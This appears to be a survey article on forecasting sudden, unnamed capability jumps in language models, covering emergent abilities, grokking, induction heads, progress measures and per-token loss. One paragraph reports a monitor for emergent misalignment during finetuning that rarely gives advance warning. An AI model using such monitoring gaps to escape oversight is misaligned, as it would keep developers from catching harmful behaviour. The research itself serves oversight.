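# Forecasting transitions in capabilities that no one has specified in advance

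## What would it mean to forecast an ability that no one has named?

A language model gains its abilities during training, and its developers do not choose most of them in advance. They set the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and then test what the model can do. Some abilities develop slowly throughout training, while others go from absent to reliable within a small part of it. A developer who wants warning of such a sudden change usually has to know which ability to watch for. Researchers who work on task-agnostic signals study whether warning could also come from measurements that are not tied to a particular ability, such as the model's errors on single words or the geometry of its internal states.

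### Training, loss and the smooth average

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training step compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually came next in a batch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities. A training run consists of many thousands of these steps. At intervals, the developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can later test the model as it was at that point.

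The error on one token is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The familiar training curve plots the mean loss over many tokens and is very regular. Across models, the mean loss also falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data and computation, and developers use these "scaling laws" to plan large runs.

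Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted this regularity with performance on single tasks. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. They explained that any one task is a "tiny slice" of what the model predicts, so performance on it can change fast while overall performance barely changes, much as a day's weather varies more than a season's average. They also noted that users can type anything into such a model, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply the right input, a problem that fitting curves to known tasks cannot solve.

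A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called such abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. They listed some two dozen cases. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed, so informed people had misjudged what more scale would do even on a test they already knew. Wei and colleagues conceded that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that these models can perform.

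How can a smooth average contain abrupt parts? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked it out for an idealised case. Suppose a model learns many separate skills, each all or nothing, starting with those that the data call for most often. Suppose also that the k-th skill matters on a share of samples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If learning a skill cuts the loss from b to a on the samples that use it, then after n skills the mean loss is approximately

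L(n) ≈ a + C · n^(−α), with C = (b − a) / (α · ζ(α + 1)),

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which here only makes the shares add up to one. This is a smooth power law, although every step in it is a jump. To test the idea they built a dataset of 500 subtasks, each asking whether three particular bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. On each subtask the loss sat on a plateau and then dropped, at a different time for each, and the mean fell smoothly. With their settings (α = 0.4) the hundredth most common subtask makes up roughly one sample in 1,800. A complete jump on it moves the average by about a twentieth of one percent of the gap between b and a.

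Natural text is messier. In the Pythia models, an open family of several sizes, Michaud and colleagues found some tokens whose loss dropped at one particular model size, but most improved at several, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) conclude that even a single token's loss curve can be a sum of sudden improvements at different times. They call a sharp gain that occurs where the ordinary loss looks flat a "hidden breakthrough".

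### Grokking and induction heads

Two cases recur throughout this literature. In the first, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The model saw half of the table and had to fill in the rest. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of the training half right, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the unseen half until about 100,000 steps, and it approached a perfect score there only near a million. It had memorised first and learned the rule much later, a pattern of late generalisation now called grokking. Researchers who later analysed how such networks compute their answers found that the mechanism for the rule develops gradually while the test score is still flat. A quantity that tracks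 this development is called a progress measure. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, caution that no study has shown that the numbers from grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

Induction heads are an example from real language models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat on the mat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and found that these heads form in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In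 the same window, the models became much better at using context, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. One-layer models never went through this transition, because an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. They did go through it when the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, which is better evidence that induction heads cause the improvement than the timing alone.

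All this appears in the average loss as a small bump. Olsson and colleagues point out that even a bump means a widespread change in behaviour, and that learning arithmetic, for example, would make only a microscopic difference to the same curve.

Both cases are changes within one training run, whereas the jumps that Ganguli and Wei and their colleagues collected are between finished models of different sizes. A jump of one kind does not imply a jump of the other. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that performance grew fairly smoothly during the training of a single model, even on tasks where it leaps from one model size to the next. A list of emergent abilities is therefore a poor guide to what will change abruptly between two checkpoints.

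### The objection from the choice of metric

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, then accuracy is about p^L (treating the tokens as independent). For a five-token answer, as p climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, accuracy goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a sudden jump. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

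Experiments also supported the algebra. On multiplication and addition with GPT-3 models, the jump disappeared when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, and a larger test set showed that the small models' accuracy had been slightly above zero all along. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where they saw the loss on the correct answer improve in small models while the official scores stayed flat. However, they could not use that improvement to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

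The objection does not explain away every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, with continuous measures, including the Brier score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, and still found the tipping point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small model hundreds of times from different random seeds, the numbers that fix its starting weights and the order of its data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than any in training and one that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers scored the runs by loss. The objection also does not apply to induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues originally measured that change in nats.

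For unnamed abilities, a more basic reply is that people can choose a smoother metric only for a task they have already identified. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that the smoother scores came only after others had discovered the jumps, and that nobody can predict an ability that nobody thought to measure. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* adds that a long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step is correct, so its success rate really does rise steeply, and that people may not know how to break a hard task into smoother parts until they have solved it. Schaeffer and colleagues may therefore be right about most of the published jumps without solving the problem of forecasting unnamed abilities.

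### What a warning could tell

A warning about an unnamed ability might cover whether something will change, when, what the change will be, and how much it will matter. For example, someone watching one of Olsson's models at 2 billion tokens could predict whether by saying "Something will change before 5 billion," when by saying "It will start at about 2.5 billion," and what by saying "The model will begin to continue repeated sequences." An estimate of the gain in nats, or of what users could then do with the model, would partly address how much the change will matter.

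A signal that isn't tied to a specific skill can, by itself, indicate at most whether a new ability will appear and when. Someone still has to find out what the ability is. The size of the signal also doesn't show how important the change is, because an ability that matters a great deal to a user or an attacker may affect very few tokens of ordinary text.

Chance also limits the first two answers. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, re-randomised its last layers 80 times and trained each copy further on the same mixture of news text and exam questions. Some copies relearned the multiple-choice format and others stayed near 0%, so the best possible forecast before such a run begins is a probability. There may be harder limits. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives that when a single attention head learns to copy using softmax, the usual way of normalising attention,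 the ability appears discontinuously as training data increase, with no precursor. With a simpler linear form of attention, growing fluctuations come first. The theory covers only one head, and its transition depends on the amount of data instead of the number of training steps, but it means that forecasters can't assume there will be a precursor.

### Forecasting, detecting and finding afterwards

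To forecast an ability is to predict it before it appears. Researchers often use early-warning language for two easier tasks as well, noticing a change while it happens and finding it in saved checkpoints after the run ends. The three differ in lead time, which is how far ahead of the change the warning comes. Suppose a training run lasts 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500, and the ability counts as having arrived when the model first passes half of some test.

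| Step | Signal | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | normal | 2% |
| 6,000 | crosses the alarm level | 2% |
| 7,000 | above the alarm level | 9% |
| 7,500 | above the alarm level | 64% |

The alarm sounds at step 6,000 and the first checkpoint past the halfway mark is at 7,500, so the lead time is 1,500 steps. The true crossing fell somewhere after 7,000, so the real lead could be as short as 1,000. An alarm at 7,500 would have been a detection rather than a forecast. If the researchers then train 20 more runs after removing whatever the ability needs from the data, and the alarm sounds in 3 of them, the false-alarm rate is 15%.

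A forecast needs to be judged on both accuracy and lead time, because an accurate monitor may give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor on models that sometimes turn broadly harmful during further training on a narrow task. Of 36 test runs, 24 crossed the danger threshold. The alarm came before the crossing in 4 of these, at the crossing in 16 and afterwards in 4, with a median lead of zero steps. It never went off in the 12 runs that stayed benign. The monitor is a good detector, and a developer could use it to stop a run, but it rarely gives advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a similar gap between accuracy and lead time in small models that were learning induction. A rule based on the loss curve and a rule based on an earlier-forming attention head were equally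 good at ranking the runs by when induction appeared, but the median notice was 50 steps for the loss rule, which Howe calls a "nowcast", and 975 for the attention-head rule.

By far the most common kind of result is a change found after it has happened. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that an internal change precedes a change in behaviour started from the finished mechanism, which researchers then traced back through saved checkpoints. Such work can establish that an early sign existed, but not how often someone watching during training would have picked it out from all the others.

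Forecasts of an unnamed ability are awkward to score. Measuring lead time requires knowing when the ability arrived, which requires a test, and someone has to know what to test for. The problem is worse if training consists of hundreds of small jumps, as in the toy dataset of Michaud and colleagues, because even an alarm that sounds at random will nearly always be followed soon by a jump. An alarm that predicts only "a change" is therefore hard to prove wrong, and it is of little use until its makers specify how large a change they mean and how soon.

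### Three kinds of unspecified ability

"Unspecified" covers several situations. An ability can be known but unmeasured, because the test is expensive or nobody has run it. CSET gives the example of help with planning a biological attack. People worried about this early, but trials of whether GPT-4 gave such help came almost a year after the model's release. In another example, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use the models this way, and developers had little reason to test for it.

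Other abilities are conceivable, but nobody has thought of them. For example, any researcher would have understood the idea that a model might solve a sum more reliably if asked to write out its steps, but researchers discovered this only after the models had been built. Asking for the steps raised the models' mathematics scores without further training.

Some abilities also have no human name. Barez and colleagues describe a study of a two-layer transformer in which some attention heads had specialised in common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. No one had documented this mechanism before, and the researchers found it by tracking how complex each head was, without deciding beforehand what sort of head to look for. They could name the mechanism once they had found it, but larger models may contain skills that fit no short description.

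An experimenter can imitate the case of a known but unmeasured ability well by picking a skill with a reliable test, keeping both the skill and the test out of the signal, and using the test only to check when the skill appeared. Kangaslahti and colleagues did something close to this with a model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped examples by how their losses changed during training, with no label for carrying a digit. Grouping by ordinary loss recovered the positions of the digits, and splitting the loss further by directions of movement in the weights also recovered carrying. However, they worked from the checkpoints of a completed run, so they identified the skill in retrospect rather than forecasting it, and they could recognise carrying because they already had a word for it.

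A rougher experiment can imitate the case of abilities that nobody has thought of. One team could plant a skill in the training data while a second team, which knows nothing about the skill, sets the alarm. The planted skills would still be limited to what the first team could imagine. No such experiment is possible for abilities without a name, because nobody can write a test that would date their arrival. Nor can anyone build the manufactured negatives, the runs in which the ability cannot form, without knowing what it needs to form.

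## Why do most warning signals require knowing the skill in advance?

Researchers have built nearly all existing warning signals for skills they already knew about, and they use that knowledge in four ways. They define what counts as the skill arriving, such as the model passing half of a test. They need examples of the skill with correct answers for the test. To predict the skill before it shows up on the test, they track a quantity inside the network, which they choose based on something they know about how the network performs the skill. They usually set the alarm threshold for that quantity by looking at runs in which the skill did appear.

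A small network that learns to add is a good case for seeing all four, because researchers understand it almost completely.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data, each a single training step here), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had found the same pattern, called grokking, in similar tables.

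The finished network adds by rotation. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a circle. Adding b to a means turning b steps further, and a turn that goes past 112 wraps round to 0 by itself. The network does this on several circles at once. On each circle, one step is an angle w_k = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, represents a and b by their positions on the circle: cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
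2. The attention heads and the neurons after them combine these into the position of the sum, cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). They use the school rules for adding angles: the cosine of the sum, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)). This equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.
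4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies and favours the answer with the highest total.

With only one frequency, the wrong answer next to the right one on the circle scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. A wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores worse at others, so adding the scores across frequencies separates it from the right answer. The main network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any one of these from the network's outputs raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except these five reduced the loss by 70%, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found the whole method.

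### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures from this description. Both start with the scores the network gives every possible answer on all 12,769 sums. A Fourier transform rewrites these scores as a combination of waves in a and b. For the restricted loss, the researchers keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, then calculate the loss. A low value means the rotation method alone is enough to solve the sums. For the excluded loss, they delete the key frequencies and calculate the loss on the training sums. Memorised answers should survive the deletion because they are spread over many frequencies, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on rotation.

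The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The rotation method develops over about 8,000 epochs, but the test score barely moves during that time because the memorised answers are still there and interfere with the method's output on new sums. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Rotation gets the training sums right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise and the network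 never grokked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later analysis of two-layer networks, also finds three stages and reports that weight decay prunes the frequencies the final solution does not use.

### What the researchers had to know

The event here is the jump in accuracy on the sums held back from training. To see it, someone has to know that the task is addition. The test examples are the other 70% of the table, and the Fourier transform needs the network's outputs on the entire table. That is easy with 12,769 sums, but nobody can list every possible input for a skill such as writing a persuasive letter.

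Computing the internal quantity requires much more knowledge. The researchers had to know that waves are the right way to describe the network, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out is specific to modular addition. They also had to know which waves to keep, and they identified those from the finished network. Five networks that they trained to add modulo 109 used five different sets of frequencies, such as 6, 7, 22 and 25 in one and 13, 23, 39 and 45 in another, so someone watching a new run at epoch 3,000 could not rely on the old list.

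Nanda and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't require knowing which frequencies the model uses. It tracks how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. This concentration rose slowly during the first two phases and quickly only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. In this case, at least, the early signal was much less clear without knowledge of the specific frequencies.

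"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" sets no threshold for the transition. It marks the phases on curves from a completed run and acknowledges having no general way to predict when the transition will come. When the restricted loss has been falling for 3,000 epochs, the transition might still be 500 epochs away, or 5,000.

Even knowing the skill in advance may not be enough, because different networks can perform it in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for modular addition. Some networks without attention use every available frequency, which would be 56 for sums modulo 113. A restricted loss that keeps only five of those frequencies would measure such a network's progress poorly.

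Other progress measures also require knowing the skill in advance. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) makes this part of the concept, describing a progress measure as an "explanation-based monitoring value" whose design depends on why the model generalises. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports more direct evidence of early progress, finding that networks compute the intermediate values of an algorithm well before their loss drops. But to find those values, the researchers had to know the algorithm and train probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal states) for each value.

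### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Nanda and colleagues took the idea of a progress measure from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced it for a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network is not told which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A rule that uses two of the right positions and one wrong one is correct exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss, so the loss of most networks stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly.

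In a million trials, no run finished almost at once, though some should have if the network were trying solutions at random until it found the right one. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on the order of the training examples.

Barak and colleagues explain the delay through the gradient, the direction in which training pushes each weight. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient pushes weights attached to the relevant positions slightly harder than the others. Any single training step is mostly noise, but the small difference accumulates. The loss starts to improve only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones. The researchers proved that, for an idealised network with long inputs, the error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the time before success.

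They plotted this hidden progress in several ways. The Fourier gap is the strongest average push on any relevant weight minus the strongest on any irrelevant weight, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the hidden set. A plot of the relevant weights over time also requires the hidden set, because someone has to pick out which weights those are. The remaining measure is the largest distance that any weight has moved since the start:

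ρ(t) = max over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|.

Anyone could calculate this measure from the starting weights and the current weights, without knowing that the task involves parities.

Tracking ρ works because a steady push eventually moves a weight further than noise does. Suppose each step moves a weight by a constant β plus random noise of typical size σ. After t steps, the constant part has moved it by βt and the noise by about σ√t. With β = 0.001 and σ = 0.05, chosen for illustration, the noise contributes more at step 400 (1.0 against 0.4), the two are equal at step 2,500, and the constant part contributes twice as much at step 10,000. Growth in ρ faster than the square root of time is therefore a sign of a consistent push in one direction. Barak and colleagues compared their network with one trained on noise, and the ρ curves clearly differed while the loss was still flat.

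That comparison supports the modest conclusion that the network is learning something systematic. Barak and colleagues claim only that one can distinguish ρ from the movement of unbiased random walks, and they do not try to describe how it evolves. They set no alarm level and measured no lead time. Their definition of a progress measure is also broad, covering any function of the training state that carries information about the time left until success. They point out that this includes a step counter for a program that checks the possible sets in a fixed order.

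Interpreting ρ would be harder in a language model. The parity network has only one thing to learn, so any consistent movement in its weights must be progress towards it. A language model learns many things, and its weights move consistently from early in training. Its ρ would therefore be far above that of a random walk almost from the beginning, so a further rise would not single out a coming transition.

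*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) says that the measures used by Barak, Nanda and a later study of group operations all exploit the structure of their tasks. That is true of the Fourier gap but not of ρ, which needs no analysis of the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* has its own measures of hidden progress that also need no such analysis, but concedes that they are harder to interpret in terms of what the network has learned.

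### The previous-token head

The best-known precursor in language models is part of the induction mechanism. An induction head finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it relies on an attention head in an earlier layer to do this. This previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. In a text that contains "Mrs Dursley", it records at the position of "Dursley" that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five steps. The previous-token head performs the first two, attending to the previous token and copying it, and the induction head performs the rest.

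Olsson and colleagues knew about this head from their earlier work on finished models. By examining the weights of small two-layer, attention-only transformers, they had found that the induction heads used the output of an earlier head. Researchers needed that finding before they could go back to a training run and look for the earlier head forming by itself. Howe did so with the public checkpoints of Pythia and of two generations of OLMo, another open family. In both families, the head was present before the model could continue repeated sequences, if the head counts as present once its score for attending to the previous token reaches 0.10.

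This signal also depends on how the network performs the skill. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way of doing induction, in which an earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then moves one place forward from there. In their altered architecture, where one layer was enough, they had mixed the previous token's information directly into the attention calculation:

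k_j ← s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1).

Here k_j is the key, the vector that helps determine whether other positions attend to token j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. Such a model can form induction heads without any previous-token head, so an alarm based on that head could miss the transition. The alarm could also go off when no transition is coming. Howe trained models on an artificial language in which knowing the previous token is useful in itself, and the previous-token head formed in all ten runs where induction could not form.

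Researchers also adjust thresholds to the kind of head. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts an induction head as formed when its selectivity ratio reaches 50, but requires over 100 for a previous-token head and over 30 for a head that attends to the first token. Someone who did not know a head's function would not know which threshold to use.

### Looking back from a known transition

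The researchers who found the previous-token head worked backwards from finished models, as do most others who study precursors. For example, one task in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that supply the name. The paper scored those heads at each checkpoint and found that they form between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, as the behaviour appears or just before it.

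The argument for a precursor is circular when the skill is unknown. People call a quantity a precursor because it changed before a transition they know about and belongs to a mechanism they have identified. Before an unknown skill appears, they have neither piece of information. Someone who inspected a language model just before induction appeared, without having heard of induction, might have noticed heads that attended to the previous token. But they would have had no reason to single out those heads, or to expect that a later layer would soon use them to continue repeated text.

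Hindsight also makes a signal look more predictive than it is. A large network has so many internal quantities that some will change shortly before any given date, and a researcher who knows the date can find them. To show that one of these is a real precursor, the researcher has to check that it does not change in the same way in runs without the transition. The run without weight decay was such a check for excluded loss.

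Tracing the final mechanism back through training could also date an ability too late, because different attention heads may have performed it earlier. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tested every head at each checkpoint in three models of about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, induction appeared by about 6 billion training tokens, but the heads that performed it changed over the rest of training.

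Another approach does not rely on the mechanism behind an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) train weak models further on examples of a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and then extrapolate to where it would appear without that training. On four benchmarks they predicted this point to within 0.1 nats of pretraining loss, in some cases from models trained with a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. However, someone still has to choose the task and supply the examples.

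The circularity is less of a problem once a skill has appeared in an earlier network. Every network that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of the rotation method, so someone who has analysed one knows roughly what to look for in the next. Nanda and colleagues suggest using mechanisms found in small models to design measures for large ones. This could work well for abilities that small models already have, but it does not help with an ability that first appears in the largest model anyone has trained, because there is no earlier example to analyse.

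### Working without that knowledge

A task-agnostic signal has to replace knowledge of the skill in each of the four places. The event could be defined by a general property of the model, such as its loss on any large group of tokens, changing by a stated amount within a stated number of steps, rather than by a test score. The examples would have to come from ordinary text, where a rare skill may barely show up. The internal quantity would need the same formula whatever the model is learning.

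Some quantities can already be measured without naming a skill. One is ρ, and another is the sum of squared weights, which Nanda and colleagues plotted alongside their two losses. This sum fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, but they link both falls to weight decay, so changing that setting could also change the curve. The learning coefficient is another candidate, although *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) still relied on the scores from Olsson and colleagues to classify the attention heads.

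When researchers test a warning signal against a known skill, they can easily let their knowledge of the skill shape the signal by accident. Suppose a signal gives early warning of addition, but only in one layer and with one amount of smoothing, and the researchers chose both after seeing when addition appeared. The signal then depends on their knowledge of addition, even though its formula contains nothing specific to addition.

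The threshold is probably the hardest to replace. A developer could measure how much the signal varies during parts of past runs when no new ability appeared, and set the threshold well outside that range. But the developer can't be sure that no new ability appeared, because tests can rule out only the abilities that someone thought to test.

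## Can the losses on individual tokens show a change that the average hides?

Developers already calculate the loss on every token to get the average loss, and this doesn't require them to specify a skill in advance. They usually keep only the average, which can hide changes in the losses on individual tokens, and simple arithmetic shows how large those changes can be.

Suppose a model learns a skill that matters for 1 token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 3/10,000, or 0.0003 nats. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over N independent tokens has a standard error of 2/√N. For the fall to equal three standard errors, N has to be (3 × 2 / 0.0003)², or 400 million. If we measure only the tokens that need the skill, the average falls by the full 3 nats, and (3 × 2 / 3)² = 4 tokens are enough.

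The figure of 400 million assumes that the earlier average is known exactly. If the two averages come from separate samples, each sample needs 800 million tokens. Running both checkpoints on the same text and subtracting the losses token by token requires far fewer. Most of the 2-nat spread exists because some tokens are harder than others, and that part cancels, leaving only the spread of the changes between the two checkpoints. If this is 0.2 nats, 4 million tokens are enough. If the loss changed only on tokens that need the skill, 90,000 tokens would be enough, of which about nine would need the skill.

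Pairing removes only the sampling noise, though. Between any two checkpoints the model also gets better at many other things, and a fall of 0.0003 nats could come from any of them. Even an exact average can't show whether a few tokens improved a lot or all of them improved slightly. Telling these apart requires looking at the right group of tokens, which is hard to find without knowing the skill.

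### How many drops make a smooth curve

The loss on a group of tokens that need the same skill often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat, drops, and is flat again:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))].

Here Δ is the size of the drop, τ is its midpoint and λ is its sharpness. If 1,000 equally common groups each drop by 3 nats over about 200 steps, with midpoints spread evenly over 100,000 steps, about two groups are dropping at any moment. Each drop lowers the average by 0.003 nats, so the average falls by 0.03 nats every 1,000 steps, in nearly a straight line. If more of the midpoints come early than late, the line becomes a curve that gradually flattens, like a real training curve.

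Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this on 64 small puzzles, some more common in the data than others. The answer to each puzzle was the parity of two hidden bits. The loss on each puzzle fell sharply at its own time, and the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop on a single puzzle.

Real text is a harder case. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They then fitted a sigmoid to the loss curve of each token in a validation set, and the average of the fitted curves closely matched the real average loss. Giving every curve the same shape and keeping only its midpoint, where half the drop in loss has happened, still reproduced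 the rate at which the average fell. The midpoints were clustered early in training, with a long tail of late ones. On average, the loss fell earliest for tokens from books and web pages and latest for code. It also fell later for tokens that can be predicted only from a long stretch of context than for those that need a few words.

This is good evidence that the timing of the drops determines the shape of the average curve, but weaker evidence that the model learns each token in one jump. A sigmoid with a small λ is a gentle slope, so the formula can fit many kinds of decline. Wang and colleagues say they use it to extract the main drop from a noisy curve, and they don't claim that it is the exact law. The drops are also smaller than in the example above, with a median of about 0.8 nats. For a drop of that size, the first calculation gives 5.6 billion tokens for the whole text and 56 tokens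 within the right group.

### Discrete skills and clusters of gradients

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues explains why the midpoints might be spread out like this. It assumes that a model learns all-or-nothing skills, called quanta, in order of how often they are useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, the average loss after n skills falls towards its floor as n^(−α). The scaling law then depends on how the number of skills grows with parameters or data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If every skill instead needs the same number of relevant examples, D samples are enough for only about D^(1/(α+1)) skills, because later skills are rarer, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution (2024)* later derived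 a similar power-law sequence of skills, one for each cluster in the data, from percolation theory, the mathematics of how clusters form in random networks.

Michaud and colleagues point out that the model could also be used to forecast when a skill will appear, if someone could estimate how often that skill would help to predict the training text. This worked only roughly in their toy dataset. They expected a subtask ten times rarer to take ten times as many steps to learn, but learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81, so it would take about six and a half times as many. A forecaster would also have to name the skill before counting how often it is useful.

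Minniti and colleagues derive that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where the difficulty depends on what the model can already do. They tested this with puzzles in which a "child" task builds on the answer to a "parent" task. When child and parent questions were about equally common, the network learned the parents first. When child questions were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent. So a forecaster would need to know what a skill could build on as well as how often it comes up. They have tested this only on puzzles and a small number-naming task, not on natural language.

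Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in a real language model by clustering tokens according to their gradients. A token's gradient describes how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight. If a model uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. They calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model, scaled each gradient to length one and measured the angle between every pair. They then used these similarities to cluster the tokens with spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping similar items.

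Many of the 400 clusters were coherent. One contained number sequences, such as numbered lists, where the correct answers differed but the same rule, predicting the next number, gave all of them. In most of the others, the correct answer was always the same token, though usually for a consistent reason.

The cluster sizes gave the theory only weak support. Plotted by rank, they fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the scaling of the Pythia models implies −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the toy dataset, where the true slope is −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

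For forecasting, the choice of tokens matters more than the slope. All 10,000 tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats, so the model already gave the correct answer a probability above 90%. Michaud and colleagues chose them this way because they wanted to cluster tokens by the mechanism the model uses to predict them, and a model that cannot yet predict a token has no such mechanism. The clusters therefore show skills the model already has. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, because these are so common, but this removed the tokens that would show induction heads forming.

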